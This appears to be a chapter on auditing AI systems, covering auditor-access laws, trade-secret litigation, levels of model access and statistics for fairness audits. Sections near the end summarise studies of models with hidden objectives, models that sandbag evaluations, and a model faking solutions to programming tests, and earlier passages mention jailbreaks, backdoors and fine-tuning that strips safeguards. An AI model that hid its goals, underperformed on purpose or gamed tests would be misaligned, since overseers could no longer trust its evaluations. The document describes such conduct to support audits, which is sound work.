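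Other states are still deciding who may act as an auditor. In 2026 California passed SB 813, which calls for a state agency to convene working groups on standards for auditors, and AB 1405, which creates a public register of them. Virginia told a legislative commission to study licensing.

### The FRONTIER Act bill

The *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bill in the U.S. House of Representatives, would give auditors access under federal law. It would cover models trained with more than $10^{26}$ computing operations and provide for two kinds of examiner, depending on the developer's size over the previous three years.

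| | Compliance auditor | Licensed verifier |
|---|---|---|
| Who must hire one | Developers with over $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending | Developers with over $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending |
| Question | Has the developer followed its own safety framework? | Are the framework and safeguards adequate? |
| Timing | Every year | Continuously, with a report at least every six months |
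| Limits the developer may set | Review on its premises, restrictions on notes and copies, confidentiality | Reasonable protocols, narrowly tailored to protect business secrets |
| Who receives the report | The developer, which publishes a redacted copy | The developer and the Commerce Department at the same time |

The largest developers would need both the compliance audit and the verifier's assessment. The compliance audit alone is weak because a developer can easily follow an undemanding framework. The verifier would judge whether a model's expected benefits outweigh its risk of catastrophe, which is a better question, but the bill does not specify a unit for measuring either the benefits or the risk.

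Both examiners would get timely access to the materials, records, staff and systems "reasonably necessary" for their work. The bill does not specify whether this includes the model's parameters or unlimited queries, so a developer and its auditor could disagree about either. A verifier's report would have to describe any material limit on its access. Verifiers would also have a reason to insist on seeing what they need, because the Commerce Department could revoke the licence of a verifier whose approved models turned out to be inadequately safeguarded, unless the verifier had identified the problem and recommended an adequate remedy that the developer did not carry out.

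A developer that blocked access would face a civil penalty of up to $1 million a day for each violation. A company that just meets the $10 billion threshold spends about $9 million a day on AI, so the penalty would be noticeable but probably not decisive. The same bill would let the Commerce Secretary suspend a model that poses an imminent risk of catastrophe, with fines of up to $10 million a day for disobeying the order.

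The bill would also stop states from imposing their own transparency, audit and incident-reporting duties for catastrophic risks from frontier models. A *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from the office of Rep. Lori Trahan, one of the bill's sponsors, names the California, New York and Illinois laws as targets. Illinois could lose its audit requirement before the first audit takes place.

Congress has not passed the bill. Its sponsors introduced it on 23 July 2026, and the House referred it to two committees (LegiScan, 2026, *US HB9925*). In August, a co-sponsor was pressing for a committee vote in September and for new language on containing models (Kelley, 2026, *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act*). By 17 September, no AI bill had reached the House floor (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*).

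### Contracts and voluntary promises

Where no statute grants access, a customer can bargain for it. A bank that buys a scoring model can insist on a clause that lets its own auditor test the software and read the vendor's records. If the vendor then refuses, the bank can sue or end the contract. Only the bank and the vendor can enforce the clause, not a rejected loan applicant. An employer in New York City whose contract lacks such a clause depends on the vendor's goodwill to complete the audit required by Local Law 144.

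Legislators can fix this by requiring certain contract terms. The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act has applied to banks and insurers since January 2025. When an outside technology supplier supports a bank's critical functions, the contract must give the bank, an auditor it appoints and its regulator unrestricted rights of access and inspection. This helps small banks most, because they could hardly get such terms from a large supplier on their own.

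Auditors who negotiate directly with the company they examine have less bargaining power. OpenAI did not have to admit the three researchers who investigated the Hugging Face break-in. According to Mission Local, they agreed not to examine how effective the company's safeguards had been or how well it had investigated and repaired the failure. Their inquiry covered 26 June to 13 July, although OpenAI had detected irregular activity in May. The researchers could refuse those terms only by giving up the investigation, and they disclosed the limits. Their findings can still be sound on the questions they examined but cannot show that OpenAI handled the excluded matters properly.

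A public promise binds a company less than a contract does. In September 2026 six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX) signed an accord with the White House that listed four commitments without dates. They accepted deadlines in December, according to *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026). By 31 December each company is to form an internal safety team, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls. Minimum internal standards for those controls are due by 31 January 2027.

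The pledges are voluntary, and companies face no penalty for missing the date. They also set no deadline for the auditors to finish. A company could meet its pledge by signing a contract on 31 December with an auditor who sees very little. The accord may still have some effect, because a company that has publicly promised to hire an auditor will find it awkward to argue later that giving any outsider access would be unsafe.

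### Trade secrets in court

Trade-secret law in the EU and the United States forbids people to improperly obtain or reveal information that is valuable because it is secret and that its owner takes reasonable steps to keep secret. It does not give the owner a general right to refuse a lawful inspection, and both systems make exceptions for people who report wrongdoing. Under US federal law, for instance, an employee who discloses a trade secret in confidence to a government official, solely to report a suspected violation of the law, cannot be held liable for the disclosure.

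On 27 February 2025, the EU's Court of Justice ruled on the conflict between trade secrets and the right to an explanation in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (C-203/22). A mobile phone company had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract after an automated credit check by Dun & Bradstreet. EU data protection law entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in such decisions, but Dun & Bradstreet argued that its trade secrets limited what it had to reveal.

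The court held that the customer was entitled to a clear explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to the customer's data. A complex formula would not be enough, but telling the customer how far different personal data would have changed the result might be. If a company believes that an explanation would reveal a trade secret, it must give the disputed information to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs the company's interest in secrecy against the customer's interest in an explanation and decides how much the customer may see. The court also ruled out national laws that always give trade secrets priority.

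This ruling entitles a refused borrower to more than a generic letter, but it does not create a right to audit. The explanation covers only one decision, so it cannot reveal a gap in approval rates between groups. The authority that receives the disputed material is better placed to ask about such a gap.

In American lawsuits, parties usually obtain the same material through discovery, which requires each side to give relevant evidence to the other. A judge can protect trade secrets by allowing only named experts to see them, under set conditions. If a party disobeys a discovery order, the judge can fine it, treat the disputed facts as proved, or decide the whole case against it.

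In *United States v. Johnson*, a criminal case in New York, the prosecution relied on software from the city's medical examiner that estimated the likelihood that a suspect's DNA was in a mixed sample. In 2016 Judge Valerie Caproni ordered the laboratory to give the defence its source code under a protective order. The defence expert, Nathaniel Adams, found that the program dropped some data from its calculations without telling the user. The defence could use his analysis, but the protective order kept it from the public, including other defendants, until ProPublica persuaded the judge to lift the order in 2017.

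The conditions of a review can make it nearly worthless. In *State v. Pickett*, a New Jersey murder case, the developer of another DNA program offered to let the defence's expert read its code if the expert accepted automatic liability of $1 million for any mishandling. The developer also estimated that reading all 170,000 lines would take eight and a half years. In 2021, an appeals court instead ordered access under a protective order.

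People wrote the rules in both of those programs, so an expert could check them by reading the code. To check the lender's learned model, the expert would also need the parameters, the data or a chance to run the model.

Courts do not always order disclosure. In *State v. Loomis* (2016), Wisconsin's Supreme Court upheld a sentence although the defendant could not examine how COMPAS had calculated his risk score. It required only that judges receive written warnings about the tool. In 2017, teachers in Houston challenged secret software that rated their performance, and a federal judge reasoned that if a public body cannot use a secret algorithm fairly, a court can stop it from using the algorithm without ordering disclosure. This remedy avoids the dispute over access, but it works best against public bodies because they owe people due process, a constitutional duty that private lenders do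 not have toward applicants.

### Companies' reasons for resisting

The best-known reason for refusing inspection is fear that rivals will copy the model. For a frontier model, security is the more serious worry. Anyone who steals the parameters can run the model without its owner's safeguards, and each additional person with access makes a leak more likely. Restrictions on copying and removing material, such as those in the FRONTIER Act bill, are a sensible response, since an auditor rarely needs to take the parameters off-site.

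Companies also cite the privacy of the people in their data. In 2021 Facebook closed the accounts of New York University researchers who were studying political advertising with the help of volunteers, citing its privacy commitments to the Federal Trade Commission. Privacy was a real concern, but an official at the commission replied that those commitments did not prevent exceptions for research in the public interest.

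Companies less readily mention liability as a reason. A written finding of discrimination can become evidence in a lawsuit, so a cautious lawyer may advise a lender not to commission an audit. US credit law reduces this risk. If a lender tests itself, for instance with fictitious applicants, and corrects any problems it finds, the results are generally privileged. The privilege does not cover analysis of existing loan files, where an approval gap would usually show up.

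Some AI companies support some rules. Anthropic supported SB 53. OpenAI's leadership opposed SB 1047 but called for a stronger SB 53 after the Hugging Face incident, and CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models* reports that OpenAI supports outside safety reviews. Such support may be both sincere and convenient, since one federal law would replace several state ones.

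### Testing without permission

An outsider with no legal right to inspect a public AI system can still use it as a customer would and record the answers. This tester needs no special access but sees only outputs, and the provider can withhold everything else. The provider can also close the tester's account or go to court. Stanford HAI's *Radical Proposal* (2021), which describes a plan by the researcher Deb Raji, reports that some companies have brought civil suits or invoked anti-hacking laws against auditors.

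The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main American anti-hacking statute, punishes access to a computer "without authorization". For years researchers could not be sure whether this covered breaking a website's terms of service. Four of them, who wanted to create fake profiles to test job sites for discrimination, sued the government over the question. In 2020 a federal judge held in *Sandvig v. Barr* that breaking such terms is not by itself a crime under the Act. The Supreme Court narrowed the Act further in *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), holding that a person who may use part of a computer does not violate one of the Act's central provisions by using that part for a forbidden purpose.

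Collecting data from a platform can still lead to civil liability. LinkedIn eventually used its user agreement to win against hiQ, an analytics company that had copied public profiles. X sued the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group that had collected posts for its research, and a judge dismissed the case in 2024 after finding that X wanted to punish the group for its criticism. The group still had to pay for its defence, and a university or a small newspaper may decide beforehand that it cannot afford that expense.

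*A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues, 2024) proposes that AI companies commit in advance to protecting such work. A legal safe harbour would be a promise not to sue people who test a system in good faith and follow rules for reporting what they find. A technical safe harbour would protect their accounts from suspension. Suspension is often the more immediate threat, because a tester who provokes harmful answers looks much like someone who wants to misuse them. To tell the two apart, a company could let an independent body such as a university vouch for researchers, or offer suspended researchers a fair appeal. If the company alone chose whom to protect, it could favour researchers who are friendly to it.

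Raji's plan relies on the state instead. A national system for reporting incidents would show where audits are most urgent, an oversight board would certify auditors, and a regulator such as the Federal Trade Commission would obtain data for them. Certified auditors would gain access that a promise not to sue them cannot provide. But certification could also exclude people. California's AB 1405 forbids anyone not on its register from offering or conducting an AI audit, so a journalist or volunteer who tests a system there will need to know whether the test counts as an audit.

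Neither proposal would make it easy to test the lender without its permission. The tester would have to submit loan applications with invented incomes and debts. In the United States, it is a federal crime to knowingly make a false statement to influence a federally insured bank's decision on a loan. Even if the bank promised not to sue, a prosecutor could still bring charges.

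## Choosing the level of access

The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, which companies can voluntarily follow to help show they comply with the AI Act, calls for "appropriate" access. That is as vague as the FRONTIER Act bill's "reasonably necessary". Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) try to make the EU's wording concrete in *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations*. They separate what an evaluator may do with the model, what the company reveals about it, and how long the evaluator has. Each permission exposes the provider to some risk, and an auditor has little reason to insist on one that doesn't help answer the audit's question.

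### Answers and probabilities

An auditor who sees only a system's answers can count its decisions and prove that a failure exists by producing it, but proving that no failure exists is much harder because nobody can try every input. Casper and colleagues point out that such testing has been unreliable for finding jailbreaks (inputs that get a model past its safeguards) and backdoors (hidden triggers that switch on a different behaviour). The auditor also sees the system only as a whole. If a chatbot refuses a dangerous request, the refusal may come from the model or from a separate filter, and the company could later change either one.

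A company can offer evaluators much more than a customer's account without fully disclosing the model. Charnock and colleagues list options such as letting evaluators turn off the filters, giving them a version without safety training, and showing them the reasoning a model writes before it answers. These options help evaluators find out what the model can do, including tasks it would normally refuse. They are also riskier, because a dishonest evaluator could use the unprotected version to plan a cyberattack.

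At the next level of access, the auditor sees the probability behind each answer. For the lender, this is the score $s$ before the cutoff is applied. If many refused applicants from group B score just below the cutoff, lowering it slightly would close much of the gap. An auditor could not tell this from the decisions alone.

With language models, probabilities can save an enormous number of queries. Suppose a model gives one exact forbidden answer once in 10,000 tries. An auditor who can only sample answers has to ask about 30,000 times to have a 95% chance of seeing it even once:

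$$1 - (1 - 0.0001)^{30{,}000} \approx 0.95$$

If the provider returns the probability of each word in a response the auditor specifies, the auditor can multiply them to get the probability of the whole response from a single pass. This works only for wording the auditor has thought of. It also creates a risk for the provider, because a skilled outsider can use the probabilities to work out details of the model's design, such as the width of its layers.

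### Internal activity, parameters and fine-tuning

A neural network produces intermediate numbers, called activations, as it processes an input. An auditor who can record them can train a small classifier, called a probe, to recognise a property from them. Casper and colleagues give the example of a chatbot that might flatter its users' politics. An auditor who sees only the chatbot's answers can only collect conversations and look for flattery. An auditor with access to activations can check whether a probe can tell conservative users from liberal ones. If it can't, the chatbot is unlikely to be adjusting its answers to their politics, though a better probe might still succeed.

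Access to the parameters lets an auditor compute gradients, which show how a small change in the input or in a parameter would change the output. The auditor can use gradients to search for inputs that make the system fail, instead of guessing. Outsiders can get some of this advantage by developing attacks on open models, where they have the gradients, and then trying them on closed ones. According to Casper and colleagues, several of the most effective attacks on GPT-4 and Claude 2 came from this method.

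Fine-tuning means training a finished model further on new examples. Developers use it to suppress dangerous abilities, but researchers have repeatedly reversed this by fine-tuning on a small number of harmful examples. An auditor who wants to know what a thief could get out of a stolen model should try fine-tuning it. The same test would add little to an audit of the lender, because its applicants deal only with the unmodified model.

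Leaking the parameters would give away the product itself, but for most of these tests the company can run the auditor's programs on its own servers, which Casper and colleagues call "de facto white-box access". The auditor could first develop the tests on a mock model. Such a service is hard to design well because some harmless-looking combinations of parameters and activations would let an auditor reconstruct the model. Casper and colleagues therefore suggest a procedure for companies to object to particular requests and get a ruling.

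The usual labels are too loose to describe these arrangements. Charnock and colleagues class fine-tuning on the evaluator's own data as grey-box access, while Casper and colleagues group it with white-box methods. Two audits that both claim grey-box access may have had very different powers, so a useful report lists the permissions the auditors had. Charnock and colleagues also note that, as of January 2026, no outside evaluator had tried full white-box access on a closed model.

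### Data, code, documents and staff

An auditor can receive training data or internal documents without any access to the model, so this is more a separate kind of access than a higher level. Casper and colleagues call it "outside-the-box" access. Researchers who examined widely used training datasets found hateful material and content related to child abuse that others had overlooked. An auditor may also need training data to judge whether a company trained on copyrighted works lawfully.

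Cen and Alur consider the training procedure arguably the most valuable intellectual property in a commercial system. The same procedure can produce many different models, so an auditor who is given it may still be unable to say how the finished model behaves. Partial disclosure can still be informative. When the social network X published the structure of its recommendation system without the parameters, the public learned that about half of the posts in a user's feed came from accounts the user didn't follow.

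Internal documents show what the company tested, what it found and what it did next. They help an auditor avoid repeating work and find areas the company didn't examine. The documents companies share vary greatly in detail. OpenAI once told METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, only that METR's findings did not contradict the company's own results. This revealed almost nothing, and METR had to take it on trust. Full test reports would let an evaluator check the company's claims, but they may describe dangerous biology or weak points in the safeguards.

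Staff can explain the documents and help with unfamiliar code, and an embedded evaluator, who works inside the company, can question them throughout the work. This takes employees' time, and an evaluator with several clients may carry know-how from one to another.

Evaluators need enough time to use the access they are given, including time to read any extra documents. The Code of Practice treats 20 business days as appropriate for most evaluations, but outside evaluators of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 had about a week.

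Charnock and colleagues combine these elements into three levels. The lowest pairs black-box access with basic information, and they consider it the minimum under the Code. The middle level adds probabilities, fine-tuning and details of the company's testing methods. They believe frontier companies could provide this level today. The highest gives access to the model's internals and full test records, for cases where the decision to release a model depends on the evaluation. The Code can be read in other ways, and the levels are based only on what companies have made public about the access they grant.

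### Is black-box access enough?

Cen and Alur argue that auditors need at least black-box access, and that it has its own advantages. An auditor who queries a lender's model, for example, tests the same model that the lender will use. The same test still works after the lender retrains or redesigns its model, and a regulator can use it to compare several lenders. The auditor can also invent applicants to see how the model would treat cases that haven't come up yet, while the lender reveals little about the model.

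Cen and Alur contrast auditing an AI system with auditing a human hiring committee, whose members would need a lot of time to judge test applications and could misreport their preferences. They argue that an AI system's answers are guaranteed to match its behaviour in practice. This claim is too strong because a provider can alter the answers, and Cen and Alur themselves list protection against manipulation as future work.

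Casper and colleagues argue that black-box access is not enough for a rigorous audit. The auditor's choice of questions shapes the result, and a developer who knows the questions can fix those cases without fixing the underlying flaw. The system's answers also give few clues about what causes a problem or how to fix it. A language model's explanation of its own decision often doesn't match how it reached that decision.

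Google told EU lawmakers in 2021 that there would always be better ways to verify an AI system's performance than direct access to source code, such as auditing its inputs and outputs. Casper and colleagues call this claim unsubstantiated. It has some merit for learned models, since nobody can check them from source code alone, but it is not a reason to deny auditors access to the parameters.

The two papers' positions are closer than their titles suggest. Cen and Alur accept that a system's answers cannot show whether its developer followed good practice, and that a privacy audit may require more than those answers. Casper and colleagues tie the level of access to the level of scrutiny wanted, so a query-only audit remains legitimate if its claims are modest. They also insist that auditors disclose their level of access, because nobody can interpret the result without knowing it.

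Researchers still disagree about how much access to start with. Cen and Alur begin with queries and add access when the evidence cannot distinguish a compliant system from a noncompliant one. They see no clear need for more than queries under New York's hiring law, which concerns selection rates. Casper and colleagues warn that developers have strong incentives to limit access unless the law requires it, so a legal minimum could easily become the most access anyone gets.

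### Access, queries and computing power measured together

Cen later worked with Salil Goyal and Daniel Ho to measure how much access helps an auditor. They trained small neural networks to act as the auditor in three tasks. They varied how much of the audited model each network could access, how many queries it received and how many parameters it had, a measure of computing power. They ran every combination 64 times with different random choices, then looked for combinations that performed equally well. If two such combinations differ in access and queries, an auditor can make up for less of one with more of the other.

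The first task was to estimate an approval gap. The researchers trained 1,650 small classifiers on artificial data with five inputs, rewarding some for a large gap and penalising others for it. The auditing network received between 4 and 100 queries. A larger network reduced the average error by 2 to 10 percentage points, and more queries reduced it by 4 to 10 points as long as the network was reasonably large. More access reduced it by only 1 to 3 points, which makes sense because the answers alone are enough to calculate the gap.

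The result for computing power is less convincing. An auditor can subtract one approval rate from another without training any network. Some of the smaller networks had layers only one or two neurons wide because the input grew with the number of queries. Their poor results probably reflect that design more than how much computing power a real auditor needs. Goyal and colleagues acknowledge that other methods might do better with the same resources.

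In the second task, the provider answered some queries with the model's response to a different input. For the lender, this would mean taking a refused applicant and reporting the result for a similar applicant whom the model approves. The auditing network had to tell such answers from honest ones across 1,500 small classifiers. Goyal and colleagues scored it by AUROC, which is the chance that the auditor's test gives a randomly chosen altered answer a higher suspicion score $T$ than a randomly chosen honest one:

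$$\text{AUROC} = \Pr\big[\,T(\text{altered}) > T(\text{honest})\,\big]$$

A value of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 means perfect separation. Even a high value can come with many false alarms when altered answers are rare.

With only final decisions, the AUROC stayed at about 0.50, no better than chance, however many queries or parameters the auditor had, because a bare "approved" doesn't show which application produced it. Averaged over the other resources, access to the model's score added 0.08, the hidden layer nearest the output added 0.06, and the layer nearest the input added 0.05, while the middle layer added almost nothing. Even full access therefore gave an average of only about 0.69. More queries helped up to about 100 per model.

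These figures depend on how carefully the provider cheats. The test used substitutes for which the model's confidence was roughly the same as for the real applicant. Without this matching, an auditor could detect the cheating almost perfectly from the score alone. The test also left out other sources of evidence, and an auditor who already knows some of the true answers can detect cheating more easily.

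The third task used real language models, with between 24 and 72 billion parameters: Mistral, Gemma, Llama and Qwen. Users had asked them whether simple statements were true, and hidden instructions told the models either to answer truthfully or to deceive. A reply counted as a lie if the model had been told to deceive and gave a wrong answer to a statement it otherwise judged correctly. The auditing network saw the question and the reply but never the instructions. The average AUROC across the four models, for the largest auditing network, was as follows:

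| What the auditor could see | 100 transcripts | 3,000 transcripts |
|---|---|---|
| Reply text | 0.70 | 0.86 |
| Text and word probabilities | 0.73 | 0.90 |
| Text, probabilities and one internal layer | 0.92 | 0.98 |
| Text, probabilities and six internal layers | 0.94 | 0.99 |

On average, 100 transcripts with one internal layer gave a better result (0.92) than 3,000 transcripts without it (0.90). Adding more layers or computing power helped little. For Mistral, however, 3,000 transcripts without internal layers gave 0.88, while 100 transcripts with one layer gave 0.85. A rule that set the necessary access based on tests of one model could therefore be wrong for another.

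The researchers then tested the same networks on lies that were not in the training data, in which a model denied knowing the answer to a hazardous question, picked a wrong option, or misdescribed its own character. With full access and the most training transcripts, the average AUROC fell from 0.99 to 0.67. When Llama and Mistral lied by picking a wrong option, the networks did no better than chance. Training on more transcripts often lowered the scores of networks with access to internal layers. These networks may have learned to recognise an instruction to lie, which is absent from most of the new cases.

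Two of the three tasks used tiny classifiers and artificial data, and the third used a benchmark of short replies. The auditing networks also learned from examples with known answers, which a real auditor often lacks. Most importantly for the dispute, the highest level of access in the study was a view of internal activity, without fine-tuning, gradient-based attacks, training data or documents. Much of Casper and colleagues' case depends on those other forms of access.

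Goyal and colleagues conclude that regulators should specify access, queries and computing power together, since more of one can sometimes make up for less of another. Charnock and colleagues write that different aspects of access do not appear to substitute for one another. For example, a backdoor stays very hard to find from a model's answers, even with the full training data. The second task supports their view, because no number of queries made up for seeing only decisions. For measuring approval gaps, however, more queries can make up for less access. A lender that refuses to reveal its parameters could reasonably offer 20,000 queries instead of 400, and the auditor would gain from the exchange.

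### Searching for hidden behaviour

Measuring a gap is easier than finding a problem nobody has described. Researchers study the harder task through auditing games, in which one team plants a secret in a model and another tries to find it. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks, Treutlein and colleagues used a model that aimed to exploit flaws in the scoring used to train it, and that they had trained to conceal this aim. Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) report in *AuditBench* that three of the four teams found the objective. The team that failed was the one limited to queries, while access to the parameters and the training data led to success, according to Goyal and colleagues.

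This game is the most quoted evidence for deeper access, but it involved one model and only one team without that access. The other teams received the parameters and training data together, so the overall result doesn't show which of the two mattered.

Later games have been less encouraging. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025) tested whether auditors could spot models that hide their abilities during an evaluation. The auditing team received five models: two that underperformed on purpose and three harmless decoys. After 160 person-hours with access to the models' answers and internal activity, the team classified one model correctly and wrongly flagged all three decoys. After another 80 hours, with permission to fine-tune the models, it classified two correctly.

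Probes on internal activity detected one of the deceptive models but also raised false alarms. Fine-tuning on a single correct worked example was more useful, restoring the full performance of both deceptive models. It sometimes improved the decoys as well, so an improvement did not prove that a model had been hiding anything. An auditor who only needs to know how capable a model is can accept that ambiguity. The game involved five models and one auditing team, too few to give reliable error rates. Abilities hidden by deliberate training may also be easier to recover than those a model conceals without being trained to do so.

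*AuditBench* replaced the human auditors with an AI agent, which made many more trials possible. Sheshadri and colleagues trained 56 models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as a preference for Russia's geopolitical interests or a habit of inventing citations. The agent, built on the small model Claude Haiku 4.5, investigated each model and then made ten guesses about its hidden behaviour. With ordinary chat, the agent's guesses included the right behaviour 35.5% of the time. The best tool raised this to 58% by having the audited model continue raw text outside the chat format, from varied openings supplied by another model.

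That tool works without access to the model's internals. Tools that need such access raised success from 40% to 47% on the easiest group of models, but lowered it by 3 to 4 percentage points on models more strongly trained not to confess. The agent often misread useful evidence or followed a false lead. In one case, a tool pointed to the format of programming problems, but the agent still did not discover that the model was faking solutions to programming tests.

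This result does not show that queries are enough, because the winning method needs a permission that an ordinary chat window doesn't offer. On the hardest models every tool did badly, with an average success rate of 22%. More capable agents may also make better use of internal evidence. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) cautions that the results of all such games can vary significantly with how the researchers implanted the behaviour, and that it is unclear whether a tool that finds implanted behaviours will find problems that arise on their own.

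### Matching access to the question

An auditor who has to justify a request for access can start from the question. On present evidence, the minimums are roughly these:

| Audit question | Least access that can answer it | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Does the approval gap exceed the limit? | Answers, in large enough numbers | The provider may alter them |
| Can the system cause a particular harm? | Answers | A failed search proves little |
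| How likely is one exact, rare answer? | Probabilities | Other wordings may be likelier |
| Does an answer belong to the input the auditor sent? | The model's score, plus internal activity if the provider cheats carefully | Detection is weak unless the auditor knows some true answers |
| Is a language model's reply a lie? | One internal layer and labelled examples, for most models | Unfamiliar kinds of lie |
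| What could a thief get the model to do? | Fine-tuning | A thief may have more time and skill |
| Did the company train on unlawful material? | Training data | The company may supply an incomplete set |
| Did the company know of a problem and act on it? | Documents and staff | Records may be missing |
| Does the model have a hidden objective? | Unsettled; flexible querying first, then internal activity and training data | No method is reliable on the hardest models |

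## Testing a system through its answers

An auditor can measure the lender's approval gap from the model's answers alone, but the result depends heavily on who the test applicants are and how many are used. Most of the work is therefore in choosing the applicants before querying the model.

### Real, synthetic and paired applicants

The most direct audit set is a random sample of the lender's real applications. In *A Brief Tutorial on Sample Size Calculations for Fairness Audits*, Singh, Xia and colleagues (2023) advise auditors to first define the population they want to describe. If they cannot sample from it at random, they should limit their conclusions to the population they did sample. For example, an auditor who buys a list of consumers from a data broker learns only how the model treats the people on that list.

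Synthetic applicants raise fewer privacy problems, and the auditor can invent as many as the query budget allows. But someone has to decide how income, debt and employment are related in each group, and the measured gap partly reflects those decisions. Invented cases may also lack the details through which bias enters. *Bias in the Tails* (2026) tested hiring models on synthetic résumés and describes its results as a likely lower bound, because real résumés also differ in language and style in ways that correlate with demographic groups.

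A paired test submits the same application twice with one difference, usually a name that suggests another race or sex. Economists developed the method by sending fictitious résumés to employers. Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026), in *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, applied it to 14 language models, each of which judged 24,024 pairs of candidates for real US job postings. Only the pairs in which the two candidates got different answers carry information about the gap. With GPT-3.5-turbo, an OpenAI model from 2023, only the candidate with the White-sounding name got a callback in 953 pairs, and only the one with the Black-sounding name in 443. The gap in callback rates is therefore

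$$\frac{953 - 443}{24{,}024} \approx 0.021$$

or 2.1 percentage points. If names made no difference, the split between the two kinds of pair should be close to even, and McNemar's test measures how unlikely the observed split would then be. A split of 953 to 443 would practically never happen by chance. Pairing also removes the noise that comes from differences in qualifications. The standard error of this gap is about 0.15 points, whereas two unrelated samples of the same size would give about 0.46 if half the candidates got callbacks.

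None of the 13 newer models significantly favoured White-sounding names, and nine favoured Black-sounding ones by up to 3 points. An auditor therefore cannot assume that a finding about one model holds for its successor.

A paired test, which changes only the applicant's name, can check a rule against treating similar people differently, but it does not measure the approval gap between groups. If the lender's model never receives a name, it will treat both members of every pair alike, yet it may still approve far fewer people from group B because of their incomes or postcodes. Auditors need a sample of applicants to check a limit on that gap.

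*Hidden in the Reasons* (Agarwal, Wilson and colleagues, 2026) used pairs of mortgage applications to look for such indirect effects. The researchers took 8,373 real applications from neighbourhoods with large minority populations and gave four small language models each application twice, first as written and then with the neighbourhood changed to a mostly White one of similar relative income in the same metropolitan area. For applications from Hispanic neighbourhoods in New York, Llama-3.1-8B refused 54.7% of the originals and 34.0% of the altered versions. Real lenders had refused every one of these applications, so the rates do not describe ordinary applicants. The prompt also stated the neighbourhood's minority share, and a model that has to infer it from an address might react less.

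The choice of signal can reverse the result. *Different Demographic Cues Yield Inconsistent Conclusions About LLM Personalization and Bias* (2026) compared several ways of indicating a person's group, including dialect and explicit statements. A single signal pointed in the opposite direction from most of the others in 32.4% of cases for race and 22.6% for gender. Names are also imperfect signals because they carry associations with class and region, as *Fairness Is Not Enough* (2025) notes. An auditor can use several signals and, as a control, add changes that should not affect the result. *Small Changes, Large Consequences* (2025) describes swapping random characters in résumés and removing line breaks. If a typo changes a candidate's result as much as a new name does, the model is unstable, and the effect of the name is weak evidence of bias.

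### When nobody recorded the applicant's group

Outside mortgage lending, US lenders may generally not ask applicants about their race. Auditors often estimate it instead with a method called Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding, which combines census figures on surnames and neighbourhoods:

$$P(\text{race} \mid \text{surname, place}) \propto P(\text{race} \mid \text{surname}) \times P(\text{place} \mid \text{race})$$

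The multiplication is valid only if surname and place are unrelated among people of the same race. *STRATA* (2025) reports that the method has an error rate of 15.1% on Florida voter records and often classifies minority residents of wealthy neighbourhoods as White.

Random errors of this size make a gap look smaller. Suppose the lender approves 50% of group A and 40% of group B, and 15% of the people given each label belong to the other group. The approval rate under label A is then 0.85 × 50% + 0.15 × 40% = 48.5%, and under label B it is 41.5%. The auditor measures a gap of 7 points instead of 10.

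Real errors are harder to correct because they correlate with wealth, which also affects approval. *STRATA* cites research on small-business lending in which such errors distorted the measured approval gap by up to 43%. *Assessing Algorithmic Fairness with Unobserved Protected Class Using Data Combination* (2019) shows that estimates of this kind generally cannot determine the true disparity without further assumptions.

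*Estimating Racial Disparities When Race is Not Observed* (McCartan, Fisher and colleagues, 2023) assumes that surname has no connection with the outcome among people of the same race, address and other recorded characteristics. On North Carolina voter records, its correction cut the error in estimated racial differences in party registration by up to 84%. An auditor of loans would have to justify the assumption again for loans. Where possible, it is better to recruit people who state their own group and agree to let the auditor submit their details.

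### Fixing the analysis in advance

Before sending the first query, the auditor should write down the main comparison, the sample size and the rule for reaching a verdict, because repeated comparisons produce false alarms.

Vohra and Ravikiran (2026), in *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, sent five language models 40,726 requests to judge job candidates, borrowers and emergency patients whose files differed only in the name. They chose one primary test and 36 comparisons in advance, with a correction that limits the expected share of false findings. None of the 36 comparisons remained statistically significant after the correction.

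A result like this is informative only if the audit could have detected a disparity if one existed. *Toward Sufficient Statistical Power in Algorithmic Bias Assessment* (2025) therefore advises researchers to check this before they conclude that a model is unbiased. Vohra and Ravikiran did so by planting disparities in the patient rankings. They measured a planted disparity of 0.50 as 0.48 and one of 0.10 as 0.08, but the margin of error for the smaller one included zero. The audit could therefore detect large effects reliably but could easily have missed small ones.

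They also came close to a false finding of their own. In a side test with reworded instructions, candidates with Black-sounding names seemed to do 0.32 points worse on a five-point scale. But the two groups had received different applications, and the difference shrank to 0.01 on the applications they shared. Every subsample therefore needs a check that its groups are comparable.

Audits of many small groups need further protection against false findings. Cherian and Candès (2023), in *Statistical Inference for Fairness Auditing*, examined 58 combinations of race, sex and age among 6,781 people whom COMPAS had scored. To flag groups whose rate of false "high-risk" labels was at least 5 percentage points above average, they used a procedure that limits the expected share of mistaken flags to 10%. To certify that groups are treated acceptably, they use a stricter method whose error limits hold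 for all the groups at once, because they consider a false certificate more harmful than a false flag.

### How many applicants the audit needs

The standard error of the measured gap, worked out earlier for approval rates of 60%, is in general

$$\text{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{p_A(1-p_A)}{n_A} + \frac{p_B(1-p_B)}{n_B}}$$

Suppose the lender's model is perfectly fair and approves half of each group. With 200 applicants from each,

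$$\text{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{0.5 \times 0.5}{200} + \frac{0.5 \times 0.5}{200}} = 0.05$$

The measured gap exceeds the 5-point limit whenever chance moves it more than one standard error from zero in either direction, which happens about 32% of the time under the usual bell-curve approximation. An auditor who only compares the measured gap with the limit would fail a perfectly fair lender in nearly one audit in three.

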